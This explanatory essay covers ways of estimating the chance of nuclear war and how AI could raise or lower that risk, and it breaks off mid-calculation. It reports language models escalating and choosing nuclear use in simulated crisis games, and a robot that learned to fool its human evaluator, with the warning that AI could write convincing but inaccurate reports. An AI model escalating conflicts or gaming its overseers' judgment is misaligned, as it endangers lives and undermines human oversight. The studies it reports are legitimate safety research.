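If the chance of war is p in every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, then

chance of at least one war in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the American cryptographer Martin Hellman dates nuclear deterrence from 1955, which gave him 66 years without a nuclear war. The table shows how likely those 66 years without one would be at different yearly rates of nuclear war, and what each rate implies for the 77 years from 2024 through 2100.

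| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 66 years without one | Chance of at least one, 2024–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 72% | 32% |
| 1% | 52% | 54% |
| 2% | 26% | 79% |
| 3% | 13% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

The record of 66 years without nuclear war makes a 10 percent annual chance of one very hard to believe. It barely distinguishes a 0.1 percent chance from a 1 percent chance, because such a record would be unsurprising at either rate. Yet the difference matters a great deal for the future. Even halving the annual chance from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the chance of a war by 2100 from 54 to 32 percent.

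The real rate also varies. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. A crisis with a one-in-three chance of war adds as much risk as 40 years at 1 percent a year, so the long-run danger may depend mostly on how often such crises happen.

Near misses give researchers more cases to study, but it is hard to judge how close each one came to nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Some accounts say the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. Others say the submarine was never close to firing. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. It gives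 none of them a probability, because some experts think many came quite close and others think none has since 1945. Near misses are also ambiguous evidence, because each shows both that something went wrong and that something or someone stopped it.

### Breaking the path to war into steps

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Its tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. Only two more steps, a fire and a loss of control, would have led to a crash. Someone who had drawn the tree of possible failures might have grounded the aircraft before the crash.

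The National Academies committee describes a similar chain for South Asia. After a terrorist attack, India sends troops into Pakistan, Pakistan uses short-range nuclear weapons to stop them, and India replies with full nuclear strikes. Suppose a serious attack happens once in six years, leads to an invasion one time in five, and the invasion leads to nuclear use one time in ten. The yearly chance would be

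1/6 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.33%

These inputs are invented, which is the method's weakness. If each were half its true value, the true figure would be 2.7 percent, and if each were double, it would be 0.04 percent. A tree can also lack a branch that nobody has thought of. Baum and colleagues tried to prevent that by mapping 14 linked scenarios, from deliberate first strikes to false alarms and inadvertent escalation, but judged that putting numbers on them would still take too much guesswork.

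Hellman's well-known estimate of the risk of a major nuclear war is about 1 percent a year, with a range of a third of a percent to 3 percent. He reaches it with a shortcut, by ruling out 10 percent and 0.1 percent and taking the order of magnitude in between. He considers 10 percent too high because 66 years had passed without such a war. One crisis on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in a thousand years, and he considers 0.1 percent too low because he thinks at least one of those would probably end in nuclear war.

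The lower bound depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Scouras reports that President Kennedy put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at up to one in 100. If 15 such crises happened in a thousand years, a one-in-three risk in each would almost certainly produce a war and would add about 0.5 percent a year to the overall risk. At one in 100, the chance that any of them led to war would be only 14 percent. If Bundy was right, Hellman's figure is too high unless other paths to war add a lot of risk.

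### Asking experts

In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20 percent. Individual answers ran from 0 to 100 percent, and only 18 people gave answers in the most common range, 1 to 9 percent. No attack occurred in that decade, which is consistent with a 20 percent chance but shows that the forecasts of 100 percent were wrong.

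Scouras objects that the survey recorded none of the respondents' reasoning, and that hardly anyone is an expert on everything the question involves. He also noticed that individual experts tend to say either 1 percent or 50 percent, which suggests that intuition gives only rough estimates here. Some confident forecasts now look wrong. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. If he had been right, the chance of reaching 2026 without such an explosion would have been under 2 percent.

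### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by having people explain their forecasts, argue with each other and compete for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament that the Lancet Commission used, but only 13 of the experts in it were nuclear specialists. In 2024 the institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran a survey about nuclear war alone. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The table gives the median forecasts from both projects and, in brackets, the constant yearly rate that each implies.

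| Outcome of incidents involving nuclear weapons | Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths within five years | 2045 | 5% (0.25%) | 1% (0.05%) |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 8% (0.11%) | 4% (0.05%) |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.55% (0.007%) | 0.074% (0.001%) |

These rates are well below Hellman's 1 percent, partly because they are for worse outcomes. A nuclear war could stop after a few explosions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030, but only a 0.5 percent chance that nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity by then.

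In the tournament, the experts' median estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. Each group's extinction median divided by its catastrophe median implies that the experts thought about 7 percent of catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 2 percent. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice*, 1 in 1,000 over the next century, is close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction. His estimate is for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which includes permanent collapse, and not for nuclear war itself.

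There are good reasons to distrust the precision of these forecasts. Most evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from questions that resolved within six months, and nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. One team found that the choice of starting rate alone could change an estimate tenfold. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts. Different panels have also given conflicting results. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. Two years later a different panel gave a 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths by 2045. The far larger disaster should be less likely, and the extra five years can hardly explain why it got the higher probability.

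The 2024 survey is more useful for showing what experts think would change the risk. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that half of the overall 5 percent chance of catastrophe comes from scenarios in which China invades. Experts thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the chance of catastrophe, but gave such fighting only a 5 percent probability. They thought a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter, and gave it a 15 percent chance of being adopted.

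### Chance multiplied by deaths

A yearly chance says little about expected harm until someone multiplies it by the number of deaths:

expected deaths per year = yearly chance × deaths if it happens

The table assumes that each year there is a 0.5 percent chance of a regional war and a 0.05 percent chance of a full-scale war. It uses the Rutgers group's figures for the smallest regional war and the full-scale war the group modeled, and assumes that the people left without food would die.

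| War | Yearly chance (assumed) | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional, no famine | 0.5% | 27 million | 135,000 |
| Full-scale, no famine | 0.05% | 360 million | 180,000 |
| Full-scale, with famine | 0.05% | 5 billion | 2.5 million |

If famine follows the full-scale war, that war accounts for about 19 times as many expected deaths as the regional one, although it is ten times less likely. Expected deaths would be equal only if the full-scale war were 185 times less likely than the regional one. Without famine, they are nearly equal, so the dispute over soot matters as much to this comparison as the dispute over probability. A famine after the regional war would also narrow the gap, but trade and animal feed could prevent most of that famine.

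This is a reason to give the worst wars more attention than their probability alone would suggest. It is not a good reason to ignore small ones, because a small nuclear war makes a large one more likely, as Scouras points out. Preventing the first nuclear explosion in a place like Kashmir or Estonia may be the best way to prevent a large nuclear war.

### What has changed since 2024

The experts answered the 2024 survey between March and August, so their forecasts don't reflect later events. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* summarizes an article from the same project that gives the same medians of 5 and 1 percent.

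Several nuclear-armed states have fought since then. In November 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which it says it might use nuclear weapons, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of the bombers that carry them. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days. The National Academies committee had described a chain of events that began this way, but the fighting stopped well before an invasion. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which may have delayed an Iranian weapon or convinced Iran's leaders that they need one. The median expert in 2024 thought an Iranian bomb would raise the risk of catastrophe by half. By August 2026, amid an Iran war, the UN Secretary-General was warning of the most dangerous nuclear era in decades (Massoud, 2026, *World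 in most dangerous nuclear era in decades, UN chief warns*).

The end of New START in February 2026 removed the cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side. Russia and the United States can now load more warheads onto existing missiles, and each must plan with less information about the other. China's stockpile has grown from about 500 warheads in early 2024 to 620. Bigger arsenals mainly make a war worse if it happens. Their effect on its likelihood is less clear, because a country that feels safe from a first strike has less reason to launch early but may take more risks with conventional forces.

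Diplomacy has done little to offset this. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) reported little progress at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in spring 2026. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons had its first review conference in December. Its members agreed a declaration, and the treaty now has 101 signatories and parties (*Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, nuclear-news, 2026). They also agreed to help victims of nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund (*Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, Arete News, 2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it can affect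 the chance of war only slowly, by changing what governments consider acceptable.

On balance, the risk has probably risen since 2024, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much. The fighting also put leaders under real pressure, and they held back from using nuclear weapons, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Would a less destructive war be likelier?

Deterrence works through fear of what a nuclear war would do. Scouras therefore asks whether cutting arsenals might make leaders more willing to risk a war, because the worst one would do less damage. He reports that the US Defense Department has made a related argument that nuclear winter helps deter war by making it more horrific. Low-yield weapons raise the same worry, because a president might use one where using a city-destroying warhead would be unthinkable.

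If a change in targeting prevented the famine and cut the toll of a full-scale war from 5 billion to 360 million, expected deaths would rise only if the war became more than about 14 times as likely. Such an increase seems implausible, since the prospect of 360 million deaths should still deter any leader who can be deterred. China deterred attack for decades with a few hundred warheads or fewer. But a smaller rise in the chance of war could offset a more modest cut in damage. For example, halving the toll would not reduce expected deaths if it also made war twice as likely.

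A nuclear war could also start from a false alarm, such as one caused by faulty radar, or a misread order, and fear of a more terrible war doesn't make those errors less common. It may even make them more dangerous if leaders who expect to lose everything feel they must launch at once. According to Scouras, the Defense Department leaves nuclear winter out of its planning. If so, the prospect of nuclear winter can't do much to restrain the United States, although other governments may take it more seriously.

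The objection is strongest against measures that make the use of nuclear weapons look controllable, such as low-yield weapons or defences meant to limit damage at home. It is weak against measures that help people outside the fighting. A grain reserve in Nigeria could save many lives after a war between Russia and the United States, and it would give neither government a reason to start one.

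## How could AI change the chance of nuclear war?

Even without controlling weapons, AI could make nuclear war more likely by misleading the people who do, leaving them less time to decide, or making them fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. It could also make warnings more accurate and compliance with treaties easier to check. Nobody can yet quantify the overall effect. No known nuclear crisis began with an error by modern AI, so the evidence comes mostly from older automated systems, simulated crises and arguments about how leaders would behave.

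### Why most alarms would be false

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Machine learning could help these systems distinguish a launch from a wildfire or a glint of sunlight. But when attacks are very rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is very accurate.

Suppose an attack happens on average once in a thousand years, so the chance on any given day is 1 in 365,000. The detector recognises 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

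(0.999 × 1/365,000) / (0.999 × 1/365,000 + 0.001 × 364,999/365,000) ≈ 0.27%

Over a thousand years, the detector would give about 365 false alarms and one true one. Cutting its false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm is real to only 2.7 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with the risk of attack that day and with the addition of a second, equally accurate detector whose errors are independent.

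| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that one alarm is real | Chance that two independent alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365,000 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders have good reason to believe them. If a leader thinks the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 but it is really 1 in 10,000, they would treat an alarm that is probably false as almost certainly real.

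AI could weaken the protection that a second detector gives. If one program merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment, a flaw in the program can produce what looks like confirmation from both. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on. They have to use test launches and simulations, which may leave out the unusual conditions that cause the next false alarm.

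### What Petrov did in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received satellite alarms indicating that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarms were false. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as light from missile engines.

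Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. The radar evidence was weak at first, because missiles from America would have taken some minutes to come into its view. He later said he had not been sure.

Some historians doubt that Petrov prevented a war, because Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar confirmation before launching. But by reporting the warning as false, he kept them from being told that an attack was under way at a very tense time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. He could do this because he had information from outside the satellite system and was willing to contradict the system. An officer who saw only an AI program's summary of all the sensors would have had much less evidence for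 judging whether the warning was real.

### Trusting the machine too much

People under stress often accept a computer's advice over their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) lists this among the risks of putting AI into nuclear operations. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on weapons, also worries that software could offer a list of retaliatory strikes to a president with only minutes to choose. The head of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to how the command analysed large streams of data.

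The best evidence of people trusting software too much comes from conventional war. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software.

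Nuclear decisions involve more people than operating a Patriot battery does, and leaders may distrust computers, as Petrov did. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both overtrust and distrust in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge overtrusted it, and those who knew the most were more balanced. Training might help, but no participant had to decide within a few minutes whether a nuclear attack was under way.

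### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Countries therefore hide missiles on submarines and on trucks that move around. AI can search satellite images and sonar recordings much faster than people can, so a government might fear that its rival could find all of its hidden missiles. That government might then launch its missiles early in a crisis, let junior commanders fire them, or build more weapons.

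Destroying all of a large hidden force would still be very hard. Suppose an attacker had a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each of eight submarines at sea. If the chances were independent, the probability of sinking all eight would be

0.9^8 = 43%

and a single surviving American submarine can carry around 90 warheads. AI also can't find a submarine in data that contain no trace of it, and seawater blocks light and most radio waves. On land, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles for weeks in 1991 without a confirmed hit on a single launcher. Satellites and drones have improved greatly since then, so this is weaker evidence for trucks than the physics of seawater is for submarines.

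Smaller nuclear forces have less protection. Britain usually keeps one missile submarine at sea, and North Korea has few places to hide its launchers. A breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose all of them, so it would be misleading to treat their chances of being found as independent, as the calculation does. In a 2018 report for RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that beliefs about what AI can do may matter as much as its real abilities. A government that wrongly thought its submarines were visible could decide to fire first.

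### Faster wars and tangled command systems

AI could also speed up conventional fighting until commanders lose track of where it is heading. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

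Financial markets had a crisis of this kind on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. Exchanges can halt trading, but nobody can halt a war between two armies whose drones are reacting to each other.

Faster conventional fighting would be especially dangerous where nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, radars or communications. An attack meant to blind an enemy's conventional forces could look like the start of a nuclear strike. Cyberattacks add to the danger because the victim may not be able to tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing to disable its nuclear forces. Kimball warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems further, and that AI could give attackers more ways in.

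Faster fighting does not force leaders to decide quickly whether to use nuclear weapons. Even with AI, an intercontinental missile would still take about half an hour to arrive, and a country whose submarines are safe from attack can wait until the facts are clear. MacAskill's comparison is a thought experiment in which everything speeds up at once. In a real crisis, leaders could still order a pause if they understood what was happening and their forces obeyed.

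### Forged information

A convincing fake video or order could make leaders think an enemy had decided to attack. A crude fake has already provoked a nuclear threat. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story in which Israel threatened to destroy his country, and he replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and nothing more happened.

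AI makes fake videos cheaper to produce and more realistic, but governments can check them using spies, satellites and hotlines. In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender, and Ukraine exposed it almost immediately. Attackers could also corrupt the data that military AI systems learn from.

A forgery would probably do more harm by inflaming the public than by fooling a president. During a crisis in Kashmir, a fake film of a massacre could make it politically risky for India or Pakistan to back down. Fakes could also lead officials to dismiss genuine messages, such as a rival's explanation that a missile launch was an accident.

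### Fear of a rival's lead in AI

A government might attack because it expected to be weaker later. If it believed that a rival's AI would soon be able to disarm it, it might try to destroy the rival's data centres first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that countries would sabotage AI projects that threatened them, and that the threat of sabotage could discourage anyone from racing ahead. But sabotage could also start a war if one side bombed a data centre and the other retaliated.

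History gives some reassurance that countries won't attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from gaining a lead in AI. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Countries have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of them had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But an AI lead is harder to judge than a bomb test, so leaders might attack based on a guess.

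A less dramatic danger is that competition leads armed forces to adopt AI before testing it properly. Limits would also be hard to agree on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by having them play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games with eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. In each game, one of five models controlled all eight countries. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games.

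Every model tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 percent of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now old. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results.

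Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a later study with newer models but fewer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played 21 games, mostly against each other but also against themselves. Both sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model also announced its intended move but could then make a different one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how far each model escalated in the 14 times it played a side.

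| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

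The game's design makes these results look more alarming than they are. A rule meant to imitate accidents sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with one that was one to three steps more severe, but never with a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an internet forum, points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out wars, both of them GPT-5.2's. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A side also gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and it won the game if it gained enough.

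The 95 percent figure is also the share of games, not decisions, that included nuclear use. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision had an independent one-in-ten chance of being nuclear, 96 percent of games would include nuclear use. According to the forum critique, even the most aggressive model took actions at or above the tactical level at most 11 percent of the time.

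*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight AI models for single decisions. It used 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time but nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time. Models chose nuclear use or threats in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies.

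The answers were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency would make the models poor advisers in a crisis, though the multiple-choice format did not let them suggest bargaining or requesting more information, as a real adviser would.

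Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results can't show that AI is more warlike than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with people in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the study, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, and three GPT models simulated similar teams. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. They differed from the experts on the rest, and some of their choices were more aggressive.

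The simulated players also agreed with each other too readily, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths didn't significantly change what they did. The game had no nuclear option, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear war.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games show how language models behave but provide little evidence of how people would. They suspect that models escalate because their training data includes books on nuclear strategy, which discuss threats and resolve far more than ways to back down, and official statements that exaggerate countries' willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data.

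The games therefore matter mainly if officials ask such models for advice. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that strategists already use these systems to inform their discussions. If a planner asked one for options, it might rank a nuclear threat near the top.

### How AI could lower the risk

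AI's most direct benefit is better warning. The false-alarm calculation shows that adding a second, independent detector can help more than improving the first one tenfold. AI could serve as that second detector if engineers kept it separate from the existing system and trained it on different data. It could also flag signs that an alarm is false, such as a glint of sunlight at the expected angle.

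AI could give leaders more time to decide by analyzing warnings faster. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officials need eight minutes to assess the warning, cutting the assessment to two minutes gives a president six more minutes to think or call the other side. Leaders lose this extra time if military planners use it to launch sooner.

AI could also help check whether countries are keeping to a treaty by counting missile silos and launchers in satellite images. Pugwash, a group of scientists who work on disarmament, included verification on the agenda of its July 2026 *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*. Kimball proposes freezing the number of strategic launchers, which Russia, the United States and others could monitor from a distance. But software that can count mobile launchers can also find them for a first strike. Inspectors could reduce this problem by counting launchers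 at agreed times and places instead of tracking them continuously.

The forum critic of Payne's study suggests an AI that could veto a launch but never start one. This might stop some mistakes, but a nuclear-armed state would be reluctant to accept it, because an enemy who hacked the system could prevent retaliation. Panda and Reddie make a more modest proposal to use language models to write scenarios and analyse transcripts for crisis games with human players, which could give officials more practice at ending a crisis. All these benefits are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than for overtrust.

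### Commitments to human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, has promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The table gives the main statements, most of which Kimball collected.

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
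| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2024 | US Congress | AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decisions |
| May 2026 | Russia | A decisive role for human involvement and judgment in the nuclear field |
| 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

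The statement by Biden and Xi was a political commitment that neither country can verify. But it was an unusual point of agreement between rivals, and it covers the step that people fear most, which is letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Even the Soviet Perimeter system left the final order to a crew in a bunker.

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear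 Nexus* (2026), no nuclear weapon state voted in favour. Three of the opponents had made a similar commitment to human control in 2022, so their votes may reflect dislike of outside scrutiny more than a wish to automate a launch.

In July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met in and near Rome. Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), holds that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems, and asks nuclear states to give leaders more time to decide and to stop planning to launch on warning. The declaration has no legal force. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes a 2025 declaration from Chicago as more specific about how to maintain human control. In December 2026, 75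 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

These promises mostly concern the final decision, but many of the dangers arise earlier, when software sorts the warnings and drafts the options. Kimball therefore wants governments to keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, and to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Outsiders would struggle to check either rule, because satellite images can show missile silos but not the software running in a command post. Launch on warning is a better subject for an agreement, since countries can move away from it in visible ways, such as storing warheads apart from their missiles. This would also give someone in Petrov's position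 more time to judge whether a warning is false.

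## What does it mean to treat AI as an amplifier of nuclear risk?

A risk amplifier makes another danger more likely or worse without physically causing the harm. Willis and colleagues put AI in this category in their 2024 assessment for the US government. Unlike asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear weapons, AI has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect", so they judge its danger mainly by how it could affect existing threats. When AI amplifies the risk of nuclear war, the harm at stake is still that of the war itself, in the same four categories of deaths, ecosystem instability, societal instability and reduced human capability.

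AI could amplify a danger in two ways. People who want a catastrophe could use it, or AI in an important system could pursue something other than what its users intended. In a 2017 example of the second problem, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked to the observer like grabbing it. An AI system that officers reward for convincing intelligence reports could similarly learn to write reports that are convincing but inaccurate.

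Willis and colleagues think AI is much more likely to contribute to inadvertent escalation than to set off a weapon that no human meant to use. But they found too little evidence to conclude that AI would turn existing dangers into a global catastrophe within 30 years. Calling AI an amplifier therefore describes how it could do harm but not how much. The word is also one-sided, since they also expect AI to reduce some risks.

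### A sum over kinds of war

Adding up the expected deaths from each kind of war gives a single figure for the whole risk. If the first kind of war has a yearly chance p₁ and would kill D₁ people, the second has a chance p₂ and would kill D₂, and so on, then

expected deaths per year = p₁ × D₁ + p₂ × D₂ + …

AI could raise or lower the chance of any nuclear war, make small wars more likely to grow, or change how many people a given war kills. The table starts from the yearly rates assumed earlier: a 0.5 percent chance of a regional war that kills 27 million people, and a 0.05 percent chance of a full-scale war that kills 5 billion, mostly through famine.

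| Assumed effect of AI | Regional war | Full-scale war | Expected deaths per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% × 27 million | 0.05% × 5 billion | 2,635,000 | – |
| Both wars become a tenth likelier | 0.55% × 27 million | 0.055% × 5 billion | 2,899,000 | +264,000 |
| One regional war in 100 becomes full-scale | 0.495% × 27 million | 0.055% × 5 billion | 2,884,000 | +249,000 |
| Better relief saves a tenth of those who would die in a full-scale war | 0.5% × 27 million | 0.05% × 4.5 billion | 2,385,000 | −250,000 |

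In the second row, AI causes about one extra war every 1,800 years. Nobody could detect such a small rise from the historical record, yet it adds 264,000 expected deaths a year. In the third row, the chance that some nuclear war happens doesn't change, but expected deaths rise by nearly as much. If AI prevented a tenth of regional wars and did nothing else, it would reduce expected deaths by only 13,500 a year. On these assumptions, AI's effect on escalation matters more than its effect on the number of regional wars.

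The sum also shows how far AI would have to reduce deaths to offset a higher chance of war. If AI raises the probability of every war by a fraction a, deaths in each war must fall by a fraction a / (1 + a) to keep expected deaths the same. A 10 percent rise in probability requires a cut in deaths of about 9 percent, and a doubling requires a cut of 50 percent.

### Why the numbers are only illustrative

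The starting rates are guesses, and so is the assumed one-tenth increase from AI, because nobody has measured AI's effect. If the yearly chance of a full-scale war were 1 percent, Hellman's figure for a major nuclear war, raising it by a tenth would add 5 million expected deaths a year instead of 250,000. At the original rate but without famine, the same increase would add only 18,000.

Willis and colleagues call this situation "deep uncertainty", meaning that analysts can't agree on how the main forces interact, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. They see no credible probability distribution for global nuclear war, and no reason to think AI will make one easier to find.

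The parts of the sum also affect each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar formula, defining risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. It treats the formula as a rule of thumb, because attackers adapt to defences and the damage they do changes what others do next. For example, a government that expected AI-guided missile defences to save its cities might accept a greater chance of war. An analyst who counted the lives saved by the defences but assumed the chance of war stayed the same would overstate the benefit.

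### Targeting and the number of explosions

AI recommendations already help armed forces choose targets in conventional wars. In a nuclear war, better information could reduce the number of explosions. Suppose an attacker knows only that a missile truck is within 20 km of a certain point, and that one warhead disables trucks within 3.25 km. Ignoring the gaps between circles, covering the whole area takes

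(20 / 3.25)² ≈ 38 warheads

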